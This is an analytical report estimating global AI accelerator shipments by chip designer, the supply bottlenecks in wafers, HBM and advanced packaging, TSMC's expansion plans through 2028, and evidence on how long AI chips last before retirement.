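Broadcom's AI revenue in fiscal 2024 was $12.2 billion, including networking chips. Its managers said custom accelerators made up roughly 65–70% of that, or $8–8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, disclosed that it spent about $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. For 2025, the same approach gives about $13 billion for custom accelerators, of which Epoch AI attributes around $12 billion to Google.

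Google's price per chip is not public, so Epoch AI builds it from the cost of the processor die, memory, packaging and other parts, and then adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPUv7 costs an estimated $4,600–5,500 to produce, and Broadcom's margin on TPUs is probably between 50% and 65%. These estimates put the price at $9,800–14,700, with a central figure of $12,000. If production costs $5,000, Google pays $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at 65%, so the same spending buys 43% more chips at the lower margin. Epoch AI therefore runs the calculation many times with values drawn from each range (a Monte Carlo simulation) and reports the median and a 90% interval.

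The mix of TPU versions has an even larger effect on computing capacity. At Epoch AI's median prices, $1 billion buys about 370,000 of the older v5e chips, equivalent to 74,000 H100e, or 244,000 of the newer v6e chips, equivalent to 226,000 H100e. Google does not publish the mix, and the estimates rely heavily on conversations with TPU experts. When Epoch AI revised them in January 2026 to assume faster switches between versions, the estimated number of TPUs rose by 5% but their estimated capacity rose by 36%, according to the changelog.

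Google's share of Broadcom's AI chip revenue has become harder to estimate in 2026 because Broadcom now has more customers. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, cited press reports of six, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in the quarter that ended in July, according to the investment site TIKR. The company began shipping OpenAI's first chip that quarter, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. This revenue once came almost entirely from Google and Meta, but some now comes from chips designed for other companies, few of which disclose what they spend.

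### Amazon, AMD and the Chinese designers

Amazon designs its Trainium chips largely in-house and reports no Trainium revenue that Epoch AI could divide by a price to estimate shipments. Epoch AI's first estimate instead started from the about 1 million Trainium2 chips installed at two large Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, at the end of 2025. Epoch AI scaled this up using guesses about what share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were at these sites and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used. One version of that calculation gave 1.9 million chips, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million, and the estimate published in January 2026 was 2.5 million. In the dataset's notes, Epoch AI said it was relatively confident that the total was above 2 million.

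On 5 February 2026 Amazon announced that just over 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI cut its estimate to match, which removed about 0.74 million H100e, or almost 4% of all AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025. The original method had overestimated the number of chips at smaller, less visible sites. The new total is much more certain, although "landed" could mean delivered or running, and the timing of deliveries within 2024 and 2025 is still uncertain. Estimates of the number of older Amazon chips also range from 200,000 to 1 million, but this has little effect on the total because each has only about 30% of a Trainium2's rated speed.

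Estimates for AMD are less certain than those for Nvidia because AMD's reported data centre revenue combines AI chips with server CPUs. For 2024, AMD said its AI chip revenue passed $5 billion for the year and $1 billion in the second quarter. For 2025, Epoch AI has to guess the AI share of data centre revenue. Its guess for the second quarter, when US export controls hit sales of one chip and demand for another was weak, is 25–40% of $3.24 billion, or $0.8–1.3 billion. It assumes chip prices ranging from $10,000–15,000 for the MI300X to $25,000–30,000 for the newer MI355X.

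Epoch AI has no model of its own for Huawei and combines other people's shipment estimates, which disagree widely. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the Ascend 910B and 653,000 of the faster 910C. The research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department gave a total of 200,000, although it may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI stayed close to SemiAnalysis, whose work was more detailed, and used 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, equal to about 530,000 H100e. Bernstein's numbers would give around 390,000 H100e.

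Cambricon, a much smaller Chinese designer, is the only company in this group that publishes unit sales. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,000 small chips meant for other devices, which leaves about 110,000 accelerators, or about 29,000 H100e.

Epoch AI does not track chips designed by Microsoft, Meta, Intel or start-ups such as Cerebras. It thinks these together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity.

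### Which estimates are least certain

Epoch AI has the most confidence in its Nvidia figures and, as of June 2026, the least in Amazon's. After Amazon's disclosure, the Huawei estimate looks at least as weak as Amazon's, because no company figure supports it and outside estimates differ by a factor of four. The top of a published 90% interval is typically about twice the bottom, but this ratio varies. For the third quarter of 2025, the interval for Nvidia's B300 runs from 461,000 to 638,000 chips, a ratio of 1.4. The interval for Google's TPUv7, which had just entered production, runs from 24,000 to 78,000, a ratio of more than three.

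The table below gives the split by designer for that quarter. The Amazon row uses the lower estimate from after the disclosure, divided evenly over the second half of the year.

| Designer, third quarter of 2025 | Chips shipped | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,030,000 | 2,370,000 | 64% |
| Google | 780,000 | 800,000 | 21% |
| Amazon | 325,000 | 220,000 | 6% |
| AMD | 115,000 | 200,000 | 5% |
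| Huawei | 200,000 | 130,000 | 4% |

Because Nvidia's share is so large, a 10% error in its figures changes the total more than being wrong about Huawei by half.

### How fast shipments have grown

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. Epoch fitted the trend line to quarterly sales, although the headline refers to total capacity. Sales growth has not been constant, so total capacity may have grown at a different rate. The two rates would converge if sales grew at a constant rate for long enough.

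*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, October 2026) found that quarterly sales had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when H100 sales surged after the release of ChatGPT, the rate was roughly sixfold. The earlier figure of 3.3-fold a year therefore combines a one-time surge with the slower growth since. Growth may have slowed further after 2024, but the slowdown in the data is not statistically significant.

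Annual shipments would be 36 times higher after three years if they grew 3.3-fold a year, and 16 times higher if they grew 2.5-fold a year. The lower rate is the better starting point for a projection from 2026, because the conditions of 2023, when AI chip sales were small and demand jumped suddenly, no longer hold.

Roughly 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, more than 10 million of them during that year. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which would put that year's sales at around 13 million. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as high, cumulative sales will reach roughly 45–53 million H100e by the end of the year. This extrapolation includes chips that are not yet running and does not subtract retired ones.

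### More chips or faster chips

Capacity can grow because companies ship more chips or because each chip is more powerful. Nvidia's shipments in the third quarter of each year, added up from Epoch AI's January 2026 data, show that the main source of growth has alternated between the two.

| Third quarter | Nvidia chips shipped | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 221,000 | 74,000 | 0.33 |
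| 2023 | 400,000 | 343,000 | 0.86 |
| 2024 | 1,066,000 | 832,000 | 0.78 |
| 2025 | 1,032,000 | 2,373,000 | 2.30 |

Between 2023 and 2024, the number of chips grew 2.7-fold, while capacity per chip fell slightly because Nvidia began selling the slow H20 to China. The next year, chip numbers fell by 3%, but capacity grew 2.9-fold as Blackwell replaced Hopper. Over the three years, chip numbers rose about 4.7-fold and capacity per chip about 6.9-fold.

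Some of the gain per chip comes from extra silicon rather than better technology, since a Blackwell GPU contains two large dies and a Hopper GPU only one. Nvidia shipped about 80% more dies in the third quarter of 2025 than in the third quarter of 2024, and capacity per die rose by about 60%. Counting dies rather than chips better measures how much factories have to produce, which limits how quickly shipments can rise.

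Google's TPUs went through a similar change a year later. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, and that the total computing capacity shipped doubled. The number of chips was almost the same as in the third quarter of 2025, but their total capacity was about 2.5 times higher because the average TPU's capacity had risen from 1.0 to 2.5 H100e.

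Growth measured over a year or two therefore depends on where the period falls in the product cycle. Nvidia had booked no revenue from Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026, so the 2.5-fold rate may be temporarily low. The first quarters with large Rubin shipments could raise capacity sharply even if Nvidia ships no more chips than before.

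## What limits chip production

Strong demand does not guarantee larger shipments, because every accelerator needs three inputs that only a few companies make. Processor dies come from silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from a memory maker, and a packaging line has to join the two. Chip output therefore follows the same minimum rule as the installed stock:

chips produced = min(processor wafers × chips per wafer, HBM supply ÷ HBM per chip, packaging wafers × chips per packaging wafer)

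### The three inputs and who makes them

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on silicon discs called wafers, which are 300 millimetres across and are later cut into dies. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. TSMC calls successive generations of its manufacturing process 5-nanometre, 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre. Nvidia's Blackwell dies come from a version of the 5-nanometre process. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUv7 and Amazon's Trainium3 use 3-nanometre wafers.

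HBM is a faster form of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. Memory makers etch vertical channels through the memory dies, fill the channels with copper, and stack eight or twelve dies. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States are the three major suppliers. CNAS reports that HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. The 288 gigabytes in one Nvidia B300 therefore use wafer capacity that could have produced at least 860 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for more than 100 phones with 8 gigabytes each.

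Advanced packaging puts the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring that connects them. Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). A failed package is expensive because the dies and memory attached to it are lost.

TSMC dominates two of the three inputs, and three memory makers control the other. Chip designers compete for this capacity by booking it early. Nvidia reserved 800,000 to 850,000 packaging wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's projected output, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

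Chipmakers need years to add capacity, although they can make a chip in months. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* assumes that processor wafers are finished about ten weeks before the accelerator is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. A new fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, partly because it needs clean rooms to keep out dust that can ruin a chip. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity for it and reach high volume.

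Packaging capacity has grown much faster. Analysts' estimates collected by Epoch AI put CoWoS capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025.

### From wafers and memory to finished chips

Epoch AI's documentation gives a formula for each input. The one for processor wafers is

processor wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer before losses × die yield × packaging yield)

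Die yield is the share of dies that work, and packaging yield is the share of packages that survive assembly. The formulas for packaging wafers and HBM need only the packaging yield.

The B300 is a useful example because Nvidia sold it in large numbers in late 2025. It has two processor dies and 288 gigabytes of HBM. The dies per wafer, packages per wafer, exact yields and memory price below are round assumptions, chosen to be consistent with Epoch AI's method:

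- **Processor wafers:** About 60 dies of 26 by 33 millimetres, close to the largest size that lithography machines can print, fit on one wafer. That is enough for 30 chips. Epoch AI gives typical die yields of 50–85%, with lower yields for larger dies. At 60%, and with a packaging yield of 95%, one wafer produces 30 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 17.1 chips.
- **Packaging wafers:** Two of these dies and eight HBM stacks need an area of about 55 by 52 millimetres. About 16 such packages fit on a packaging wafer, which gives 16 × 0.95 = 15.2 finished chips.
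- **HBM:** Allowing for failed packages, each finished chip uses 288 ÷ 0.95 = 303 gigabytes. At $15 per gigabyte, that costs about $4,550.

Epoch AI measures HBM supply in dollars, so any comparison with that supply requires an HBM price. For packaging, it estimates about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 66,000 at the end of 2025, which implies roughly 191,000 wafers in the last quarter of 2025.

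| Input | Needed for 1 million B300s | World supply, fourth quarter of 2025 | B300s this would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers (5-nanometre family) | 58,000 | 640,000 | 10.9 million |
| Packaging wafers | 66,000 | 191,000 | 2.9 million |
| HBM | $4.5 billion | $11.2 billion | 2.5 million |

HBM runs out first. The packaging supply would allow about 18% more chips than the HBM supply, and the supply of processor wafers more than four times as many. If the assumed memory price were below about $12.70 per gigabyte, packaging would run out first instead. HBM is also the tightest input in Epoch AI's own estimate, which uses the actual mix of chips and a range of values for each quantity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used 97% of the world's HBM that quarter and 84% of CoWoS packaging capacity.

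A forecast in H100e also depends on which chips the inputs go into. An H200 uses six HBM stacks and a B200 uses eight. IFP calculates that if HBM output cannot rise, making 100,000 H200s for China could delay 75,000 B200s for American buyers, who would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained.

### How the tightest input changed

Packaging limited chip production in 2023, when demand for H100s surged, and capacity was still tight more than a year later. Epoch AI estimates that the four large designers used 98% of CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then added capacity faster than the designers' needs grew, and they used 83% to 86% of it for the rest of 2025.

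HBM supply became tighter over the same period. The four designers used about two thirds of the world's supply during 2024, 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth. One cause was Nvidia's switch from the B200 to the B300, which has 50% more memory per chip. HBM also became the largest component cost. Components for the four designers' chips cost $52.1 billion in 2025, including $31.5 billion for HBM, $8.3 billion for packaging and $7.0 billion for processor wafers.

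HBM was scarcer in 2024 than the figures suggest. At the end of that year, 36% of supply did not go to the four designers, but much of it was not spare because Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before American export controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone shipped them about 7 million stacks in December. The share not going to the four designers fell to 15% in the next quarter. The 97% figure for late 2025 is also uncertain because it depends on guesses about how much memory Nvidia held in inventory.

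CNAS named finished processor wafers as one of the tightest constraints on AI chips in 2026, although Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used only about 10% of advanced wafers in 2025. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were running at around 70% of capacity in early 2025 but have been near or above 100% since late that year, partly because TSMC delayed maintenance to increase output.

The two findings are compatible because the 10% covers 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre wafers together. Most of Nvidia's chips in 2025 used the 5-nanometre process, and several leading designs then moved to the 3-nanometre process at about the same time. SemiAnalysis expected AI to take about 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026, or about 960,000 wafers a year at the production rate of late 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply that the four designers used about 380,000 wafers of both types in 2025. The two estimates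 may not cover exactly the same chips, but the difference is large enough to indicate a sudden jump in demand for 3-nanometre wafers.

In January 2026, Wei said the bottleneck was TSMC's wafer supply, not electricity. In March, a Broadcom product director said TSMC's limits had "choked the supply chain in 2026", and OpenAI's chief operating officer said the bottleneck was memory. Suppliers benefit when their products seem scarce, because customers are encouraged to order early, but AI companies have less reason to exaggerate a shortage that holds back their own products. Full production lines and rising memory prices also support what the companies said.

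Packaging remained a problem for some buyers. TSMC's packaging capacity was still tight in July 2026, according to *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026). The scarcest input therefore depends on the chip and on what its designer has already booked. One company might have plenty of wafers but too little memory, while a competitor is short of wafers instead.

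### Why manufacturers expanded cautiously

Wafer and memory capacity was short in 2026 partly because manufacturers had invested little two or three years earlier, and construction takes two to four years. Spending on AI chips soared after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but CNAS found that TSMC and the main memory makers spent less on capital investment in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. Memory makers were losing money at the time.

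Their caution came from experience. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, carmakers and electronics companies cancelled chip orders because they expected a recession. When demand recovered, chip makers had given the capacity to other customers, and the resulting shortage cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion in 2021. Chip makers then expanded, partly in response to orders that turned out not to reflect real demand.

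The problem was double ordering. A customer that needs 100 chips and expects to receive only half of its order may order 200, or place the same order with two suppliers. Manufacturers then see demand for 200 chips and build enough capacity to meet it. Once supply improves, the customer cancels the excess, and the manufacturers have to pay for idle factories.

The same problem makes present shortages hard to measure. Wei said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what TSMC's advanced lines could produce, but the true gap was smaller if customers were ordering more than they needed. In January 2026 he expressed doubt about whether AI demand was real, saying "I'm also very nervous about it", and warned that careless investment would be a disaster for TSMC.

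TSMC has since looked for evidence beyond the orders by asking its customers' customers, mainly cloud companies, about their plans. It has also sent staff to check datacentre construction and power supply in the United States, according to the October earnings call transcribed by 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*. These checks can show whether the chips will have somewhere to run, but not whether the datacentres will earn enough to justify another round of orders.

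Memory makers have even more reason for caution. Their products are largely interchangeable, so prices fall sharply when supply exceeds demand, and new factories often open after the shortage that prompted them has ended. There were more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, and only three main ones remain. For the survivors, missing some sales in a boom is much less dangerous than owning an underused factory in the next slump.

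### Growth at the expense of phones and PCs

AI chip production could grow quickly despite this low investment because accelerators initially used a far smaller share of advanced wafers and DRAM than phones and PCs did. AI companies could therefore increase production by outbidding phone and PC makers for existing capacity.

AI has less room to grow by displacing other chip customers as its share of production capacity rises. If total capacity is fixed, AI's use of it can grow tenfold from a 10% share, but by at most two thirds from a 60% share. SemiAnalysis projects that AI will use 60% of 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. That increase in share alone would allow 43% more AI wafers in 2027, and displacing the remaining customers after that would add another 16%. Further growth would have to come from new capacity or from more computing power per wafer.

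TSMC's total manufacturing capacity has historically grown slowly, by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. Quarterly sales of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Most of the difference has come from better chips and a larger share of TSMC's output going to AI.

AI is already displacing other uses of memory on a large scale. It now accounts for most of the demand for DRAM, according to CNAS. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025. CNAS also cites analysts' forecasts that memory shortages and higher prices will shrink the PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026. IFP cites reports that Nvidia cancelled new gaming GPU releases for 2026 and planned to cut production of some existing ones by 30–40%, freeing memory for AI chips.

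Outbidding other buyers works less well for processor wafers. Some customers have reportedly offered TSMC twice the normal price, but Wei told shareholders in June that he would avoid price increases, as Morales reported in *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’* (2026). TSMC also holds capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, in case AI demand falls. Long-term contracts commit much of the rest, so a new buyer may be unable to get capacity at any price. For these reasons, and for lack of memory, production cannot reach the theoretical maximum in the B300 table, 10.9 million chips a quarter.

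### Expansion in late 2026

TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget to $60–64 billion in July and kept that figure in October. About 70–80%, or $42–51 billion, is for advanced processes, and another 10–20% is for packaging, testing, mask making and other uses. TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction worldwide. It plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six plants elsewhere, and it expects annual 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027.

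The extra 3-nanometre wafers will take longer. 张's transcript gives these dates for the start of mass production:

| New 3-nanometre fab | Start of mass production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

Production builds up gradually after a fab opens, and accelerators reach buyers about ten weeks after their wafers are finished. Most of the effect of new fabs on chip shipments should therefore come in 2028 or later.

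TSMC can increase 3-nanometre production more quickly by converting 5-nanometre equipment. The company says its advanced processes share 85–90% of their tools. Its accounts are consistent with such a shift. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, total revenue grew by 16%, the 3-nanometre share of wafer revenue rose from 30% to 33%, and the 5-nanometre share fell from 33% to 28%. That implies about 28% more revenue from 3-nanometre wafers in one quarter and slightly less from 5-nanometre ones, though prices and the mix of products could account for part of the change. Conversion also reduces the 5-nanometre capacity that Blackwell AI chips need.

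Equipment is now limiting expansion too. In June, Wei said that TSMC was short of tools for making advanced chips and that toolmakers blamed shortages of their own components (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). The finance chief, Wendell Huang, said on the July earnings call that "we do not foresee any bottlenecks to our capacity expansion plans", but by October he was describing equipment supply as tight.

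At a groundbreaking ceremony for TSMC's fifth Arizona fab in December, Wei blamed the wafer shortage on late deliveries from three major toolmakers, ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research, and joked that customers who wanted more wafers should ask them, according to 三立新聞網's *沒多餘晶圓了！魏哲家點名3大設備商高層「台積電晶圓不夠去找他們要」* (2026). TSMC's own planning probably contributed. Its forecast of its equipment needs nearly doubled within about six months, according to remarks by a senior vice president in AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026), and toolmakers could hardly have prepared for the increase.

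TSMC has become less optimistic about when the wafer shortage will end. In April, Wei suggested that supply could meet demand in 2027. By October, TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Wei said that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests as TSMC expanded (郑, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, 2026).

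Memory supply is unlikely to recover sooner. In December 2025 Micron said it could meet only half to two thirds of its customers' demand. Samsung plans to raise its HBM capacity by nearly 50% by the end of 2026, but it has only about a fifth of the market, so this would add roughly 10% to world supply. SK Hynix and Micron do not expect mass production from their new HBM fabs before 2027, and SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030. Each new generation of accelerators also needs more HBM per chip.

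Shortages of other parts could limit the supply of working AI systems even if there were enough wafers, memory and packaging. Broadcom has also named optical components and printed circuit boards as supply limits, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026). Optical components carry data as light between servers, and circuit boards hold the chips and connect them to power and one another. The article gives no quantities, so the size of these shortages is unknown. CPUs could run short too, because AI agents that browse the web and use other software need more of them. TSMC also makes chips for most CPU designers, so more CPUs would compete with accelerators for some of the same wafers.

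## When old chips leave the stock

Retirements are harder to observe than shipments, because owners rarely announce that they have switched chips off. Forecasters therefore assume a lifetime, and published figures for AI chips range from one to nine years. Much of that disagreement comes from using "lifetime" to mean three different things.

### Physical, economic and accounting life

A chip's physical life ends when it breaks for good. Its economic life ends when running it no longer pays, even if it still works. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads the purchase cost in its accounts.

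A chip's accounting life does not directly affect when it leaves the stock. A company can write a chip's value down to zero and keep running it for years, or scrap it early and record the remaining value as a loss.

Estimates of a chip's physical life and economic life can differ a lot. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) gives one estimate of five to ten years for physical life and three to five years for economic life. It also quotes David Bader, a professor of data science, who expects a chip to do 18 to 24 months of useful training work and then another five years of inference.

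A chip that no longer trains frontier models still belongs in the stock, because it can run smaller jobs or serve users. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip design's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it appeared. For five designs, starting with Nvidia's V100 (the predecessor of the A100), the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. A chip bought two years after its design's release would therefore have about two years of frontier training, close to Bader's figure.

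### Why retirement hardly matters in a boom

Suppose shipments grow by a factor g every year and every chip lasts exactly L years. If this year's shipments are D, last year's were D/g and those of the year before were D/g². The total ever shipped is

D × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …)

The retired chips are those shipped L or more years ago. They form the same series, starting from a smaller first term:

(D ÷ g^L) × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …)

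Dividing the second expression by the first gives

retired share of everything ever shipped = g^(−L)

The same fraction gives this year's retirements as a share of this year's shipments, because the chips retiring now shipped L years ago.

| Growth in shipments | 3-year life | 5-year life | 8-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1.5-fold a year | 30% | 13% | 4% |
| 1.2-fold a year | 58% | 40% | 23% |

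The first row matches the growth in shipments since 2024. At that rate, the last two years of shipments would make up 84% of the stock even if no chips were ever retired, which is why Epoch AI can leave retirements out of its sales totals.

Actual sales give a similar answer. About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, perhaps 13 million of them in that year. Epoch AI estimates that newly installed capacity was 2.7 times as large in 2025 as in 2024, which suggests sales of about 5 million in 2024 and 2 million in all earlier years. If every chip stopped working after three years, the 2 million sold before 2024 would be out of use by the end of 2026. Cumulative sales should by then be 45–53 million, so about 4% of all the capacity sold would be lost.

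Ignoring retirement is much riskier in a long forecast than in a short one. If 2026 shipments are 2.5 times those of 2025 and growth then drops to 20% a year, retirements will make the same jump one chip lifetime later, when shipments are growing much more slowly.

| Million H100e | Shipments | Retirements, 3-year life | Retirements, 5-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 39 | 5 | under 1 |
| 2028 | 47 | 13 | about 1 |
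| 2029 | 56 | 33 | 5 |
| 2030 | 67 | 39 | 13 |
| 2031 | 81 | 47 | 33 |

If chips last five years, a forecast that ignores retirement would overstate the stock by less than 2% at the end of 2028 but by 18% at the end of 2031. If they last three years, the errors would be 17% and 68%. The dispute over how long chips last therefore has little effect on counts of today's chips, but it matters a great deal for forecasts that include a slowdown.

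### Fixed lifetimes, linear retirement and survival curves

Chips do not all retire at the same age, so the retired share is the average of g^(−L) across all chips. Chips that retire young count heavily in this average because they come from the newest and largest batches. A wider spread of lifetimes therefore raises the retired share even if the average life stays the same.

The next table compares four patterns with an average life of five years, assuming that shipments grow smoothly through each year.

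| Pattern of retirement | Retired share at 2.5-fold growth | Retired share at 1.2-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip lasts exactly 5 years | 1% | 40% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1.5 years | 3% | 42% |
| Linear, from 0 to 10 years | 11% | 46% |
| Same chance of retirement at every age | 18% | 52% |

In a boom, the shape of the retirement curve can affect the estimated stock more than a year or two of average chip life. A fixed lifetime is easy to calculate, but it keeps every chip in a batch until the whole batch retires at once. Linear retirement removes too many new chips, unless early failures are common. A survival curve can combine a few early failures with faster losses later, but it requires data on chips of different ages.

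Epoch AI used the bell curve in an earlier estimate, running to 2024, of Nvidia's installed base. It chose an average lifetime of five years as a middle value between estimates of about three and nine years, then repeated the calculation with each of those. The installed base grew 2.3-fold a year in all three cases. The total was about 4 million H100e with an average of five or nine years, and about 3 million with an average of three.

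"Linear retirement over five years" is also ambiguous. If a fifth of each batch retires every year until none is left, the average life is two and a half years. With shipments growing 2.5-fold a year, 22% of all chips ever shipped would then have retired. *Supply Capacity Model* uses linear retirement with a life of five or six years, depending on the scenario. The notes to its first version call the five-year figure a placeholder. According to the later version, extending the life from five to six years cuts the shipments needed to maintain a constant stock by about 17%, because owners replace a sixth of the stock each year instead of a fifth.

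### What the failure records show

*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) collects several of the main failure records. Epoch AI's Nvidia estimate adds one from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States ran from 2012 to 2019 and replaced with Summit. Delta is a research system at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA).

| System | Chips | Period | What was counted | Result |
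|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 training | 16,384 H100s | 54 days | Stoppages due to GPUs or their HBM | 220 |
| Delta | 448 A100s | 895 days | GPUs physically replaced | 4 |
| Delta | 608 H100s | 146 days | GPUs physically replaced | 2 |
| Summit | 27,756 V100s | 5.5 years | GPUs that ever had a double-bit memory error | 0.4% |
| Titan | 18,688 older Nvidia GPUs | 6 years | Failures, not all permanent | One per GPU every 2.9 years |

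The most widely quoted GPU failure rate comes from Meta's training of the language model Llama 3. Meta recorded 419 unplanned stoppages, 148 of them caused by faulty GPUs and 72 by HBM. Those 220 failures occurred over about 2,400 GPU-years, or roughly nine per 100 GPUs a year. Epoch AI counts 268 GPU-related failures in the same run, or about 11 per 100. The lower rate matches Bader's statement that 9% of GPUs fail each year, compared with about 5% of CPUs.

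A job can stop without a chip dying, however. One fault can halt a job running on thousands of GPUs, and Zeoli points out that operators can fix most memory errors by remapping the faulty row and restarting. The same GPU can also cause several stoppages. Even if 9% of chips died every year, 62% would still be working after five years, which does not fit a maximum lifespan of three years.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) examines hardware and system software failures in two of Meta's research clusters, and ways to limit their effect on jobs. Meta worked with Nvidia on new health checks that improved reliability over time, so a failure rate depends partly on how well the operator runs the cluster. A rate measured soon after installation may overstate the rate in later years.

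Records of physical replacements are more useful for estimating retirement. Zeoli's annual rates for Delta are 0.36% for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100, which correspond to the four and two replacements in the table. With so few events, the true rates could plausibly be from 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100 and from 0.1% to 3% for the H100. The number of H100s is also uncertain. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of Delta's reliability, lists 320 rather than 608. With 320, two replacements would be a rate of about 1.6% a year.

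These rates are low, but they come from young chips. The H100 record covers less than five months, so it cannot show whether failures become more common in the fifth or sixth year.

Titan's GPUs, which are older chips, each failed on average once every 2.9 years, but not every failure destroyed the GPU. If it had, only about 36% would have been alive after three years, and many more survived. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* examines the published survival curves for the best-cooled section of the cabinets, where more than 95% of GPUs lasted three years. After six years, more than 90% were still alive in the coolest positions in that section, but only a little over 60% in the warmest. In those warm positions, losses rose from under 2% a year in the first three years to as much as 14% a year in the next three, so extrapolating from the early years would have missed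 most of the losses.

Summit's chips ran at more than 80% utilisation, so heavy use did not quickly ruin their memory. But the 0.4% figure covers only double-bit errors, which the hardware can detect but not correct, so it is not a total failure rate.

Together, these records are evidence against a three-year physical limit for well-cooled chips. They can't show how many H100s will last eight years, because the oldest H100s are only about four years old. H100s also draw much more power than A100s, so records from older chips may overstate how long H100s will last.

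### The dispute over economic life

The claim that AI chips last one to three years spread widely in 2025. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Kshirsagar attributed the short life to physical wear and rapid obsolescence, and contrasted it with the five or six years companies use in their accounts. Sayers was still repeating the range in August 2026, in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, and blamed constant use, heat and a lack of maintenance.

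The evidence for the physical part of this claim is weak. Kshirsagar cites an unnamed Google architect, who said he thought heavily used chips would last "three years at most" but gave no failure data. Goedecke traced the quotation to a 2024 social media post by an anonymous investor. The post seems to show an interview from a service that pays industry insiders to answer questions.

Google's and Amazon's public statements contradict him. Google says it has seven- and eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilisation, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Both companies benefit if people believe chips last a long time, and Google has not said what share of its original TPUs are still running. The statements are good evidence against a three-year maximum but weak evidence of the average lifespan.

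The dates when cloud companies withdrew old chips are somewhat better evidence. According to Zeoli, Google and Microsoft withdrew Nvidia's K80 about seven years after its launch. Microsoft withdrew the V100 after eight years, and Google withdrew the P100 after nine. These ages are measured from each model's launch, so chips bought later were younger when they were retired. They also show only when the last units were withdrawn, and the companies may have retired others earlier. Software support can also affect the timing. Nvidia ended support for the V100's generation in CUDA, its programming platform, a month before Microsoft withdrew the chip.

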